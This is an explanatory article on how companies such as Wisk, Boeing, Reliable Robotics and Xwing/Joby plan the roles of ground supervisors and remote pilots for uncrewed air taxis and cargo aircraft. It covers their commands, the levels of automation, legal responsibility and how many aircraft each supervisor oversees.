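# Supervisor roles in industry plans for autonomous cargo aircraft and uncrewed air taxis

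## The companies, their aircraft and the people who supervise them

Several companies are developing aircraft that carry cargo or passengers with no pilot on board. Software flies the aircraft from takeoff to landing, while a person on the ground watches the flight, talks to air traffic control and steps in when the plan has to change. Most of the cargo aircraft are existing small planes refitted with automatic controls. The air taxis are new electric vertical takeoff and landing aircraft (eVTOLs) that carry a few passengers on short trips in and around cities.

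In the United States these aircraft are still at the testing stage. By December 2026 no eVTOL had received a type certificate, the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) approval of an aircraft design, according to *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) from the trade publication AIN.

The companies use different names for the person on the ground. Reliable Robotics uses "remote pilot", which is also the usual regulatory term for someone who controls an aircraft from the ground. Wisk and its former owner Boeing use "multi-vehicle supervisor", because this person would oversee several air taxis at once. Boeing's *Concept of Operations for Uncrewed Urban Air Mobility* (2023), which the two companies prepared together, states explicitly that the supervisor is not a remote pilot, since automation does the piloting. The term "ground supervisor" covers both jobs.

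### The people and equipment behind a flight

Wisk's supervisors would work in a fleet operations center, the building from which an operator runs its flights. The company's paper *Putting the Human into Autonomous Flight with Human Oversight* lists their colleagues: a fleet manager who plans, schedules and dispatches the aircraft, a hospitality manager who answers passengers' calls for help, and a ground crew who board the passengers and prepare the aircraft for its next flight. The supervisor starts and monitors each flight and can send the aircraft an instruction, such as a new landing site, but has no stick or pedals for flying it.

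The supervisor sends instructions and monitors the aircraft over the command link (often "C2 link"), a radio or satellite data connection. If the connection fails, which engineers call lost link, the aircraft follows a preprogrammed plan on its own.

Pilots must look out for other aircraft and keep clear of them. US rules on this assume, as Boeing notes, that the pilot is on board, so an aircraft without one needs another way to do this. The industry's solution is called detect and avoid. It uses sensors and software, on the aircraft, on the ground or both, to find other traffic and keep the aircraft away from it.

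Many test flights also carry a safety pilot who can take over from the automation, so a flight described in a headline as "autonomous" may have had a pilot on board.

### Why developers want the pilot off the aircraft

Cost is the clearest reason to take the pilot off the aircraft. Wisk's air taxi has four passenger seats, so a pilot on board would mean one pilot for every four passengers, compared with one for every 90 on a 180-seat airliner with two pilots. Boeing expects remote supervision to eliminate the weight and cost of the flight crew. The saving in wages, however, depends on how many aircraft each supervisor can oversee. If every air taxi needed its own supervisor, the operator would still pay one salary per flight. Wisk considers its planned ratio of one supervisor to three aircraft essential to affordable service, according to AIN's *Wisk Tests 1:3 Supervisor Ratio for Autonomous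 eVTOL Aircraft Flight*.

The companies also want to fly far more often than a crewed fleet could. GovConWire's *Reliable Robotics Raises $160M to Advance Autonomy System* reported that Robert Rose, the company's co-founder and chief executive, argued in April 2026 that aviation must "scale safely" to meet demand and that automation eases the constraints on it. Pilot supply is an obvious constraint, since a fleet with a pilot in every aircraft can grow only as fast as operators can find and train pilots. The companies make this argument less directly than the one about cost. The closest that Wisk's website post *Creating a New Role in Aviation* comes to it is a promise that supervisor jobs will be open to a wider pool of candidates than pilot jobs are, and the post gives no figures for a pilot shortage.

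Another argument is safety. In a letter to a congressional committee, Reliable Robotics (2025) wrote that automatic taxiing, takeoff and landing, together with better navigation, will prevent the most common causes of fatal accidents. If so, that is a reason to automate the aircraft, but not by itself a reason to remove the pilot, because a pilot on board could have the same equipment, as the pilot of the company's first product will.

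Boeing and Wisk plan to keep a person on the ground partly because they want to begin within the existing airspace system rather than wait for a new one. Controllers in that system direct traffic largely by voice, and instrument flight rules are written for a pilot who answers controllers and carries certain duties. The companies therefore need a person who can speak to controllers and accept legal responsibility for each flight. They expect machines to handle more of the communication under later flight rules.

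Wisk also defends the arrangement as a sensible division of labor, in which the aircraft handles frequent and time-critical tasks and the human is free for complex ones that seldom arise. The company presents this as one more step in a long history of computers taking over work on airliners, including that of navigators and flight engineers. It adds that computers already perform about 93% of the functions on a commercial airliner, but does not explain how the functions were counted. Even if the figure is right, the remaining 7% may include the hardest decisions.

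### Wisk

Boeing and the aircraft developer Kitty Hawk formed Wisk as a joint venture in 2019, and Boeing became its sole owner in 2023. In August 2026, Archer, a rival air taxi developer, agreed to buy Wisk and two other Boeing businesses, the drone maker Insitu and the airspace-technology company SkyGrid (Cook, *Self-flying air taxis and drones*, 2026). The purchase closed by December 3, and Boeing gained a seat on Archer's board (AIN, *Archer Completes Acquisition of Boeing’s Wisk, Insitu, and SkyGrid*, 2026). Archer may revise the plans for supervisors that Wisk and Boeing wrote before the sale. Aviation Week once described Wisk as the only major air taxi startup to design for full autonomy from the outset, while Archer and Joby Aviation began with piloted aircraft.

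Wisk hopes to certify its current aircraft, the Gen 6. Wisk (2025) called it the first autonomous passenger aircraft to be a candidate for US certification. It seats four passengers, has a range of up to 145 kilometers (about 90 miles) and cruises at up to 120 knots. The first prototype flew in December 2025 and the second in May 2026.

On its first flight the second aircraft took off vertically, hovered and performed "chirp" maneuvers, control inputs of changing frequency that show engineers how an aircraft responds. As of May, both aircraft had yet to make the harder transition from hovering to flight on the wing. AIN's *Wisk Aero Makes First Flight With Second Gen 6 eVTOL Aircraft Prototype* (2026) reported that Wisk planned a third prototype and expected certification and passenger service by the end of the decade. In November the company opened a vertiport, a landing site for air taxis,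 at its test base in Hollister, California, where it will test navigation in poor visibility and landings without GPS, according to AIN's *Wisk Opens Vertiport for Autonomous eVTOL Testing* (2026).

Wisk also faces a whistleblower lawsuit. In *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit*, Popa (2026) reported in July that the suit accuses Wisk of cutting FAA-required software testing to meet a deadline, then firing the manager who raised the matter internally. No court finding supports the allegation so far. It would be serious for any aircraft maker, and more so for Wisk because its software does the pilot's work.

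### Reliable Robotics

Reliable Robotics, a California company founded in 2017, fits its automation to an existing aircraft, the Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, a single-engine turboprop common among small cargo carriers. The company flew a much smaller Cessna 172 with no pilot on board in 2019, and in 2020 it made an automated flight between airports 200 miles apart with a pilot and an engineer on board, according to The Robot Report. It flew an uncrewed Caravan in 2023.

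The company plans to certify its system in two steps. The first product handles engine start, taxi, takeoff and landing but keeps a pilot in the cockpit. The second moves the pilot to a ground station. In October 2026, Rose expected the first certificate within 18 to 24 months, between April and October 2028, and said the ground-based pilot was at least three years away, in late 2029 at the earliest. Dina (2026) reported both estimates in *Reliable Robotics raises $115M and tops $1bn for self-flying planes*. In April 2026, the company had also given 2028 as its target for the first certificate, according to Alcock (2026) in *Reliable Robotics Raises $160 Million to Advance Autonomous Flight System*.

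The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Visits Reliable Robotics* (2026), a statement on the secretary's tour of the company in June, included a start date for test operations but none for certification. The 2028 and 2029 dates are the company's expectations, which the FAA did not endorse in that statement.

Meanwhile, the company is taking part in the eVTOL Integration Pilot Program, a federal scheme that lets aircraft fly real missions before they are certified. Despite its name, the program also admits conventional airplanes. In October 2026 a Caravan flew at Albuquerque's airport with its remote pilot in Mountain View, California, and a safety pilot on board. *Remotely Piloted Caravan Flies at Albuquerque Sunport* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Reliable's own cargo airline plans automated flights from Albuquerque to Santa Fe, New Mexico, and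 Durango, Colorado. The company is also building a detect-and-avoid radar, which Rose expects to have certified by the end of 2027.

### Xwing and Joby

Xwing, a San Francisco company, also chose the Caravan. Its automation system, Superpilot, made what the company called its first fully autonomous gate-to-gate flight in February 2021. Xwing meanwhile ran a cargo airline of 35 unmodified Caravans, with pilots in full control, and collected data from about 400 flights a week to refine the software. When a reporter visited, the company expected approval for cargo flights without a pilot by 2024 and regular operations in 2025, according to Weitering's *Human in the Loop*.

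Neither date was met. Joby Aviation, which is developing a four-passenger air taxi, bought Xwing's autonomy division in June 2024, according to Goldstein's *Joby Completes Autonomous Caravan Exercise With U.S. Air Force*. Joby kept flying the automated Caravan, covering thousands of miles over the Pacific and Hawaii during the Air Force exercise. In September 2026 the aircraft, now called the J208 and still a test aircraft, flew 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina, according to AirPro News' *Joby Aviation Completes First Autonomous US Transcontinental Flight* (2026). An operator monitored the journey from the ground, and Joby reported that the safety pilot on board made no control inputs.

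### Elroy Air and EHang

Elroy Air's Chaparral is a hybrid-electric cargo aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. The helicopter operator Bristow flew it in Louisiana in late August 2026, in the first uncrewed flights under the federal program. The Chaparral has no FAA type certificate. China's aviation regulator issued a type certificate in October 2023 for EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat air taxi with no pilot on board.

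### Complacency and skill decay

People who supervise automation can become complacent, checking a system less than its possible failures warrant, usually because it has been reliable. For example, an airline pilot whose autopilot has leveled off at the selected altitude on every flight for years may gradually stop watching the altimeter through the last few hundred feet of a climb. If the autopilot then fails to level off, the aircraft could be well above its assigned altitude before anyone notices.

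Skill decay is the loss of ability that comes from rarely practicing a task. A pilot who lets the autopilot fly nearly every approach will, after some months, land less smoothly by hand in a gusty crosswind, even if they watch the instruments closely. A supervisor could likewise be alert but out of practice, or the reverse.

Boeing and Wisk say software should check that each aircraft keeps to its route because "people are poor at simple monitoring functions". They have nonetheless made monitoring a large part of the supervisor's job.

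### What the public documents can establish

Most of the public information about these jobs comes from the companies that hope to create them. The fullest account is Boeing and Wisk's 68-page concept paper, written mostly in the future tense. It is good evidence of what the two companies intended in 2023, but not that the system works. The companies make multi-vehicle supervision conditional on proof that it is at least as safe as existing piloted flight. Butterworth-Hayes, an outside reader, wrote in *Wisk Aero's latest ConOps* that the human's role as the ultimate back-up was still unclear.

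Company posts are less formal and sometimes more revealing. In one, Wisk said it had tested its supervisor screens with both pilots and non-pilots and adjusted the design after each round. It declined to share the specific findings, so readers can't tell how well the participants performed.

Press releases are most useful for dated events. Wisk's (2026) announcement of its second prototype's first flight is solid evidence that the aircraft flew and of what it did in the air. Forecasts deserve more caution. Uber's air taxi division once expected service in 2023, Joby bought the division and aimed for 2024, and manufacturers later moved their targets to 2025 and 2026, but nobody bought an eVTOL air taxi ticket in any of those years.

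Reporters who visit a company can see things its announcements leave out. Weitering watched Xwing's safety pilot sit with his hands in his lap during an automatic landing. She also saw him fly by hand near Concord, California, because the FAA did not allow the experimental aircraft to fly itself over densely populated areas. Xwing told her that Superpilot could avoid other aircraft automatically, but during her visit ground controllers made every change to the planned path. A demonstration on a single day when nothing went wrong reveals little about rare failures.

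Official announcements have gaps as well. As Ryan pointed out, the FAA did not specify whether a safety pilot was on board Reliable's October flight. AIN reported that detail later. Companies may also give regulators test results, procedures and training plans that they never publish, so a company may have a plan for a subject such as supervisor training even if its public documents omit it.

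## What a supervisor does and may command during a normal flight

Boeing and Wisk's 2023 concept paper divides an air-taxi flight into 20 numbered steps, from forecasting passenger demand to charging the aircraft back at the gate. Boeing expects most flights to last 30 minutes or less and cruise between 1,200 and 4,000 feet above the ground. The supervisor becomes involved at step 6 and hands off responsibility at step 18.

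### Accepting the flight

A fleet manager writes the mission intent, the complete plan for the flight. It contains the route and its timing, the weather, the expected battery use and reserves, known delays and alternate landing sites. The fleet manager updates it with the latest forecast shortly before departure. Air traffic controllers approve the flight plan, and the vertiport manager confirms the reserved landing pad and gate.

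The supervisor must then review the mission intent and accept or reject it. Accepting it makes them legally responsible for the flight and gives them final authority over the plan. They can change the plan themselves, and anyone else needs their approval to change it. The aircraft acts without their approval only for collision avoidance or lost link. After accepting the mission intent, the supervisor uploads it to the aircraft.

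It is unclear how thorough this review would be. US rules require a pilot in command, the pilot legally in charge of a flight, to become familiar with "all available information concerning that flight". Boeing uses the same phrase to describe what the mission intent contains. In the numbered steps, though, the supervisor reviews "the main details". Boeing does not specify which details those are or how long the review should take, although the supervisor would be responsible for the whole plan, including any parts not read closely.

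Under Boeing's plan, the supervisor cannot inspect the aircraft because they work in the fleet operations center, not at the vertiport. Ground staff with their own training and certification decide whether it is fit to fly, check its weight and balance after loading, and report that it is ready. The supervisor remains responsible for the flight and must make sure that these checks are complete and that the passengers have had a safety briefing. By contrast, *Autonomous aircraft* (Paul and Murphy, 2024), a post on Xwing's website, lists the preflight inspection among a pilot's ordinary duties.

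### Takeoff and cruise

When the aircraft is ready, the supervisor asks controllers for clearance. A single clearance covers the takeoff and the entire flight plan, subject to confirmation each time the aircraft enters another control facility's airspace. The vertiport manager permits the ground crew to tow the aircraft to the pad, because Boeing assumes the aircraft cannot taxi under its own power. The supervisor must also check that outside services, such as the network that carries the command link, are available along the route.

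They then send the aircraft an "authorized for takeoff" signal, which allows the software to start the takeoff within a reserved window. If the aircraft is not in position in time, the fleet manager, the vertiport manager and controllers negotiate another window, and the supervisor updates the mission intent to match.

During the flight, the supervisor must monitor the aircraft from a workstation that tracks its position, condition and battery charge, and the surrounding winds. Software compares the aircraft's progress with the plan and alerts the supervisor if, for example, a headwind has delayed it enough to disturb other traffic. The supervisor may then ask controllers to approve a different speed or path. If the supervisor sees a hazard ahead, such as a storm, they may select another route from a database.

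When there is time, the fleet manager prepares the change and coordinates it with controllers, and the supervisor approves and uploads it. When a controller wants an immediate turn, the supervisor directly sets a heading or an altitude, much as an airline pilot does on an autopilot panel. The supervisor cannot decline a controller's instruction in normal flight. Their "final authority" therefore covers the operator's plan and most of the automation, but remains subject to air traffic control.

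Boeing expects such instructions to be rare because the air taxis would keep to fixed routes that avoid most other traffic. A recorded or synthesized voice could even handle the radio calls that pilots make when they enter a new controller's area. Unless the controller instructs otherwise, the aircraft continues under its original clearance. On a smooth flight, the supervisor might therefore say little or nothing to controllers between takeoff and the approach.

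Wisk and NASA rehearsed these exchanges in a simulation that Wisk announced in July (Wisk, 2026). Supervisors in Wisk's laboratory in Mountain View, California, talked with air traffic controllers in a NASA tower simulator. The controllers used existing tools and procedures, and the simulated aircraft followed fixed instrument routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area. The teams recorded how quickly people responded to messages, but the announcement contained no figures.

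### Landing and release

Before the approach, the supervisor, the vertiport manager and controllers confirm that the landing slot is still available and that no unexpected traffic is near. If the clearance or the vertiport's landing instructions do not come, the supervisor must decide what to do, and may put the aircraft in a holding pattern, delay its arrival or divert it to another vertiport. The supervisor must decide quickly because an electric aircraft has little energy to spare for hovering or long detours.

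If the landing area is clear, the supervisor checks the aircraft's systems one last time and orders the landing. The software lands the aircraft, detects the touchdown and switches off the motors. The supervisor then verifies with the ground crew that the aircraft is disarmed, so people can approach it safely, and tells the fleet manager that it has landed.

After the postflight checks, the fleet manager receives a final mission report and the supervisor disconnects the command link. Disconnecting it releases the supervisor from responsibility for the aircraft. Under Boeing's plan, a link failure in flight does not release the supervisor.

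On a normal flight, the supervisor therefore takes almost all required actions before takeoff or around landing, and only watches in between unless something changes.

A supervisor could also pass an aircraft to a colleague in mid-flight, for instance at the end of a shift, under procedures that regulators would have to approve. Xwing also designed for handovers, and Paul and Murphy describe a communications system that can transfer responsibility between supervisors in the same control center or in different ones. Joby, Xwing's successor, supervised the Caravan's coast-to-coast trip from two sites, one in California and one at an Air Force base in South Carolina. Ryan (2026), in *Joby Flies Autonomous Caravan Coast-to-Coast*, reports that the aircraft flew up to 2,323 miles from its supervisor. It also changed its route to avoid thunderstorms, but Ryan does not report whether the supervisor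 or the software chose the new route.

### The three levels of automation

Boeing and Wisk sort the aircraft's functions by how much a human can intervene in them.

- **Human within the loop:** The software follows a fixed and predictable sequence of tasks. A person must start it and supervise it directly, and may interrupt it. Ordinary navigation along a planned route belongs here.
- **Human on the loop:** The software selects from a fixed set of actions to reach a goal, without direct supervision, although a person may step in. This level covers navigation when something has gone wrong, including the choice of an emergency landing zone.
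- **Human over the loop:** The software decides its own course of action, and a person cannot intervene. Stability control, the constant small adjustments that keep the aircraft steady in the air, works this way.

The term human "over" the loop is misleading because it suggests the most power, when this person has the least. All three levels can operate within the same minute. While an air taxi follows its route through gusty air, the supervisor can change the route but cannot adjust how the aircraft responds to each gust.

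The labels "in the loop" and "on the loop" are a poor guide to who can do what, and the actual commands are a better one. Boeing places ordinary navigation in the loop in one passage, but elsewhere describes the onboard databases of routes and terrain as support for "on the loop" navigation. Companies also use the terms differently from one another. Paul and Murphy call Xwing's whole system "human-on-the-loop", including its routine taxiing, takeoffs and landings. Reliable Robotics (2021) advertised "pilots-in-the-loop" for a Caravan whose remote pilot likewise instructed it to taxi, take off and land.

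### Why collision avoidance needs no approval

Collision avoidance is the clearest case of the aircraft acting without permission. Wisk's *Self-Flying Aircraft* (2024) describes four layers of protection against other traffic. Planners draw routes away from busy areas. Before takeoff, an approval process checks each flight plan for conflicts. Controllers keep aircraft apart during the flight. If these measures fail, the aircraft's sensors detect the danger and its software steers away.

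People have time to think in the first three layers but may have very little in the last. At the concept's top cruising speed of 120 knots, two air taxis meeting head-on would approach each other at four nautical miles a minute. If a supervisor took ten seconds to notice an alert, understand it and press a button, the aircraft would be about 1.2 kilometers closer together. The command link could add more delay or fail altogether, and the aircraft must still be able to avoid traffic if it fails.

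For this reason the aircraft automatically carries out a "resolution advisory", an urgent instruction from the collision-avoidance system, such as to climb or descend. On most airliners the pilots fly this maneuver. Boeing's supervisor acts only afterward and may command the return to the planned route, unless the aircraft returns by itself.

Boeing's plan is less clear about whether the supervisor could stop such a maneuver once it had begun. Boeing classes detect-and-avoid maneuvers as "over the loop", a term it defines as ruling out intervention. In its list of assumptions about the aircraft, however, it says supervisors may intervene in hazard avoidance but are not required to. This passage also covers weather, terrain and obstacles, so Boeing may have been thinking of slower hazards. Being able to intervene would matter if a faulty sensor reported a nonexistent aircraft and the air taxi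 began to climb toward a real one.

Boeing also lets the software change the aircraft's speed to keep its distance from the aircraft ahead, and adjust its path to avoid a hazard at the landing site. In both cases the supervisor is again "over the loop".

### Commands without a stick

Like Wisk's supervisor, Xwing's has no stick or rudder pedals and "cannot directly manipulate the flight controls", as Paul and Murphy wrote. The supervisor tells the aircraft what to do, and the software works out how to bank, climb or change power to do it. Boeing's concept and Wisk's description of the role together provide for these commands:

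| Command | When the supervisor would use it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Authorize takeoff | After clearance from controllers | The software starts the takeoff within a reserved window |
| New route | A hazard or delay lies ahead | Stored routes only, with controllers' approval |
| Heading and altitude | A controller redirects the aircraft | Boeing expects this to be rare |
| Change of speed | The flight is off schedule or too close to other traffic | Controllers must approve or request it |
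| Hold or delay arrival | Landing clearance has not come | Battery charge |
| Alternate landing site | The planned site is unavailable | Battery charge and available sites |
| Land | The landing area is clear | A final system check comes first |
| Immediate precautionary landing | Continuing the flight seems unwise | The aircraft carries out the landing itself |

According to Wisk's *Autonomous Flight*, a flight supervisor can send a new command when something unusual occurs, and the aircraft executes it by itself. Wisk says its current test flights already work this way.

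Nobody on board could give a command that was missing from the supervisor's list. Jon Lovegren, Wisk's head of autonomy, told a reporter who asked about the cockpit controls that there is no cockpit. Aerospace America's *Wisk shares details of its nearly autonomous concept of operations* reports that the cabin screens give passengers information and that passengers cannot take over the aircraft. Lovegren described the supervisor, who has final authority, as someone who can "potentially alter the flight" or talk to controllers.

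Xwing's 2022 demonstration at Yolo County Airport, near Sacramento, illustrates such a command. Weitering watched one of the circuits from the trailer that served as Xwing's control center. The Caravan taxied to the runway, recognized the markings where aircraft must wait, and stopped. The airport has no control tower to clear aircraft for takeoff, so Craig Milliard, the company's flight test operations manager, checked the local traffic and gave the go-ahead himself.

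While the Caravan circled the airport, another small aircraft began taking off from the runway. Milliard pressed two buttons to order a "right 360". The Caravan left its planned path, flew a small circle to the right and returned to its route. By then, the other aircraft had room to depart.

Milliard noticed the conflict, judged that the Caravan should wait and chose the maneuver, and the software flew it. Milliard explained afterward that two buttons were enough because Xwing had already automated parts of the standard traffic pattern around an airport. A supervisor who needed an unusual maneuver would have to build it from simpler commands, if the system allowed that, or do without. At Yolo, a safety pilot in the cockpit could have flown the circle by hand if the Caravan had not followed the command.

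The example differs from Wisk's plan in that Milliard was managing traffic at an airport where pilots decide the order of takeoffs and landings among themselves. Under Wisk's plan, a controller would usually decide the order, and the supervisor would mostly pass the controller's decisions on to the aircraft.

### Reliable Robotics' remote pilot

In Global Aerospace's *The Future of Autonomous Aircraft* (2024), Myles Goeller, then chief business officer of Reliable Robotics, explained that the company's remote pilot will work through a flight management system (the computer into which pilots enter a route) and a custom panel for managing the flight path. The pilot will not use a yoke, rudder or throttle lever to move the aircraft's controls. Goeller expected the pilot to concentrate on the aircraft's systems, the flight plan and air traffic control.

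Rose, the chief executive, compared the choices at the control station to a menu. He told the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, in its *Flying without a pilot*, that the remote pilot would most often pick one to keep clear of other traffic. If another aircraft or a vehicle strayed onto the runway, the remote pilot could order a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons its landing and makes another lap of the airport. This go-around is very similar to Milliard's two-button circle.

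Reliable used this station for its 2023 flight with nobody on board. The Caravan flew for 12 minutes at Hollister, California, while Danah Tommalieh, formally the pilot in command, sent commands from Mountain View. She was a commercial pilot and engineer who had helped design the interface. When she pressed a button to talk, a satellite link carried her voice to the aircraft, whose radio broadcast it to others on the frequency. Aerospace Testing International reported that the team had loaded the waypoints remotely and that the system also specified the altitude along the route.

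In separate trials with the FAA, Reliable Robotics changed the Caravan's route and speed in flight and updated its flight plan to avoid simulated weather. A test pilot on board observed each flight and FAA controllers took part, according to FLYING's *Reliable Robotics Demos Automated Flight System in FAA Trials*. Wisk's supervisor would be able to give the same kinds of commands.

The two jobs therefore differ mainly in name as far as control of the aircraft goes. Reliable Robotics' announcement of its 2023 flight supports this reading, since the company wrote that a remote pilot "supervised" the aircraft. A 2021 AIN report went further and wrote that the company's future ground-based pilots would simply be available to help when needed.

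The supervisor's title is also unsettled among the companies behind Boeing and Wisk's concept. *Autonomy 101*, from SkyGrid, which contributed to the concept, calls the person on the ground the "remote pilot in command". Software proposes a new route when a hazard appears, and this person approves or rejects it. The concept rejects that title, but under it each flight must still satisfy the instrument rules' definition of a pilot, and the supervisor is the obvious candidate.

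The two jobs are organized differently. Reliable wrote in 2021 that its remote pilots would manage the flight plan much as a pilot on board does. Wisk's supervisor receives a finished plan from the fleet manager, who also prepares most of the later changes. The supervisor also has to divide their attention among several aircraft. Collision avoidance may also differ. Aerospace Testing International reported that Reliable intends to use an FAA algorithm that provides alerts and guidance, but did not specify whether the remote pilot or the aircraft would start the maneuver.

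Reliable also has a practical reason to keep the word "pilot". It was seeking FAA approval without exemptions or special conditions, and a system with a recognizable pilot in command is easier to fit into rules written for pilots. Its second certificate is meant to cover the control station, the command link and the detect-and-avoid system. Wisk has also included its ground control system in its type certificate application, according to Goldstein in *Wisk Sees Path To Autonomy Without Rule Changes*. The FAA would have to examine the supervisor's equipment whatever title the companies give the role.

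### Responsibility without manual control

Goeller said that Reliable's remote pilot has "final authority and responsibility" for the operation and safety of the flight. Boeing assigns the same authority and responsibility to the multi-vehicle supervisor. Both companies would thus make someone who cannot fly the aircraft responsible for it.

An airline captain is also responsible for what the autopilot does, which is most of the flying on a typical trip, but the captain can disconnect it and take the controls. The ground supervisor can only send another command, which the aircraft's software has to carry out. A new heading works well if the software is flying the aircraft properly but toward the wrong place, but it may not help if the fault is in the software that keeps the aircraft stable.

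In a presentation about supervising several aircraft, NASA researchers cited 2016 work by Pritchett and Bhattacharyya to note that a human who is responsible for a system must monitor it when the system has the authority to act. Automation would relieve the supervisor of flying, but the supervisor would still have to monitor the aircraft. The presentation also draws on the role of the "pilot monitoring", the airline pilot who is not flying but keeps track of the flight path and energy and points out problems. The comparison fits the supervisor's daily work quite well, but it fits less well in a crisis because an airline's monitoring pilot has a set of controls within reach.

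SkyGrid justifies human oversight with an example in which missing data causes the software to wrongly classify a path as clear, and the person on the ground notices the mistake and overrides it. This works only if the person has information that the software lacks or has misread. SkyGrid's remote pilot has no window and learns about the surroundings from data on a screen. If the screen lacks the same data as the software, the pilot may be no better informed than the software.

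The companies accept these limits for several reasons. Wisk's main reason is how it divides work between machine and human. Its representative Oord told the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) that this division would free the ground operator for "high-level aeronautical decision-making".

Rose makes a similar case for Reliable. His company and Boeing agree that a human should make the high-level decisions, but they do not fully agree on which decisions those are. Rose told AOPA that automation should handle basics such as keeping the wings level, while people are best at quickly deciding where to land an aircraft in trouble. Boeing has the software make that choice first and lets the supervisor override it.

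Safety is another reason to give the supervisor no stick. Without one, a supervisor cannot stall the aircraft by pulling too hard, but they also cannot take over by hand if the automation fails. Whether this is safer overall depends on how often the automation fails compared with how often pilots do, and neither company can yet answer that with data from commercial service.

The command link is another reason for engineers to leave out manual controls, although the companies say less about it. Flying by hand requires constant small corrections, each based on what the aircraft has just done. Paul and Murphy acknowledge that satellite links can bring longer delays. A correction for a gust can make the disturbance worse if it arrives late, although a late instruction to divert may still be useful. The software must be able to do all the flying anyway, because the aircraft has to be able to finish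 its flight if the link fails.

Wisk's best answer to the problem of responsibility is that its aircraft's behavior is predictable. The company says it is not building "a black box of AI" and that its software follows set procedures deterministically, so the same inputs lead to the same actions. The mission intent includes possible contingencies and alternate landing sites, so a supervisor who accepts it agrees in advance to much of what the aircraft might do. It is more reasonable to hold someone responsible for actions they could foresee.

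This argument holds only if the supervisor understands the plan in some depth, and reviewing its main details may not be enough. It also does not cover defects, since deterministic software can still be wrong. If an air taxi crashed because of a programming error that no command could have corrected, the supervisor would have been legally responsible for the flight, but Wisk would have written the software and the operator would have chosen to use it. Boeing's concept does not explain how the three would share liability.

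## How many aircraft each supervisor is meant to oversee

Boeing and Wisk plan for one supervisor to oversee up to three air taxis at once, a supervision ratio (supervisors to aircraft) of up to 1:3. Assigning more aircraft to each supervisor saves on wages, but it also divides the supervisor's attention among more flights.

### The figures the companies have given

Boeing sets out a timetable for the whole air taxi industry, in which air taxis carry a pilot until 2028. From 2028 to 2032, a supervisor on the ground would oversee up to three aircraft, and after 2032 "many", a number the concept does not specify. A more detailed roadmap in the same paper adds a stage in between, when the first new flight rules for automated aircraft arrive and supervisors oversee an average of three. An average of three is a looser limit than a maximum of three, since a supervisor could oversee two aircraft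 in one hour and four in the next.

Wisk's first air taxi services could also start with fewer than three aircraft per supervisor. In a footnote, Boeing says the ratio may be 1:1, 1:2 or 1:3, depending on the operation, human factors studies (research into how people perform with their equipment), regulators' approval and safety limits. One supervisor per aircraft would therefore still follow the plan. Boeing and Wisk write that earlier human factors studies informed parts of the concept, but the paper's reference list and bibliography include no such studies.

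Xwing gave an older, less formal figure in 2021, when Jesse Kallman, then its vice president of commercialization and strategy, described a remote station from which one pilot could control three to five aircraft. His remark appeared in *Reliable and robust satcom are critical*, an article by Inmarsat, the satellite company that supplied Xwing's long-distance command link. Kallman said cargo operators were "really interested in" that range, so it is better evidence of what customers wanted than of what Xwing had designed or tested. Joby, which now owns the technology, appears not to have published a ratio.

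Reliable Robotics also appears not to have published how many aircraft each supervisor would oversee. According to NBAA, the company plans to begin with a remote pilot supervising the flight and a test pilot on board. In its 2021 business case, the company stressed that flights would not depend on which crews were available locally, and that remote pilots could work from control centers in several time zones and handle more than one or two flights a day. A cargo pilot who lands at a small airport in the morning may have nothing to fly until the evening, whereas a remote pilot could spend those hours supervising other flights. This would save money even if each pilot supervised only one aircraft at a time.

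It is unclear whether EHang or Elroy Air has set a ratio of aircraft to supervisors. The consultancy LMI wrote in a report for NASA that many cargo companies and aerospace experts envision a single pilot remotely flying "numerous aircraft".

### How much each extra aircraft saves

If 30 aircraft are in the air and each has its own supervisor, the operator needs 30 supervisors on duty. Higher ratios reduce the number as follows:

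| Supervision ratio | Supervisors for 30 aircraft | Reduction from 1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 30 | None |
| 1:2 | 15 | 50% |
| 1:3 | 10 | 67% |
| 1:4 | 8 | 73% |
| 1:5 | 6 | 80% |
| 1:10 | 3 | 90% |

Giving each supervisor a second aircraft removes 15 positions, and a third removes five more. Going from three to five, the top of Kallman's range, removes only another four. In general, if each supervisor already has *r* aircraft, adding one more for each removes 30 / (*r* × (*r* + 1)) positions before rounding, so the benefit shrinks quickly as *r* grows.

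An operator therefore has a strong financial reason to reach 1:3 and a much weaker one to reach 1:10. The savings beyond 1:3 still matter for a very large fleet. An operator with 3,000 aircraft in the air would need 400 fewer supervisors at 1:5 than at 1:3.

The table understates how many supervisors an operator would need. A Wisk supervisor is responsible for an aircraft from before takeoff until after landing, so an aircraft that is still boarding can count as one of the supervisor's three. If each 30-minute flight also required ten minutes of supervision on the ground, an operator with 30 aircraft in the air would have about 40 under supervision and would need 14 supervisors instead of 10.

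Supervisors also need breaks, and when one is handling an emergency, someone else has to be free to take over that supervisor's other aircraft. Ten supervisors who are already overseeing three aircraft each cannot take on any more.

### What the 1:3 figure depends on

Boeing says one supervisor could oversee three aircraft in "today's" airspace system, but only if operators and air traffic control set up several arrangements for air taxis.

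The most important element is the network of fixed routes, which would make controllers' interventions rare. Operators would also sign letters of agreement with individual air traffic control facilities about local procedures. Under these letters, each air taxi would keep its own distance from the one ahead, join other traffic at set intervals and require fewer radio calls. The supervisor would rely on accurate flight predictions, automatic tracking and up-to-date information about weather, traffic and landing sites.

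Wisk would need the FAA to approve the routes and the air traffic control facilities to accept the agreements. The case for three aircraft per supervisor would be weaker in a city where controllers wanted a normal number of radio calls, even with the same aircraft and software.

A flight of 30 minutes or less leaves little time for the wind or traffic to depart from the forecast, so the plan the supervisor accepted is likely to remain valid. But shorter flights also mean more frequent takeoffs and landings, when the supervisor has the most to do. A supervisor who always had three aircraft in the air on 30-minute flights would handle a takeoff or landing every five minutes, on average. Boeing's shortest typical trip, 30 nautical miles, takes about 15 minutes at 120 knots. With three aircraft on trips that short, a takeoff or landing would come every two and a half minutes, and the supervisor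 would also have to review the plan for each new flight.

All of these arrangements aim to reduce how often an aircraft needs a person. NASA's working group on supervising multiple vehicles has suggested that workload depends more on the number of exceptions requiring human intervention than on the number of aircraft, according to Saephan and Sadler's *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (2025). If the group is right, a supervisor could handle three aircraft easily on a calm day but be overloaded by the same number in a storm.

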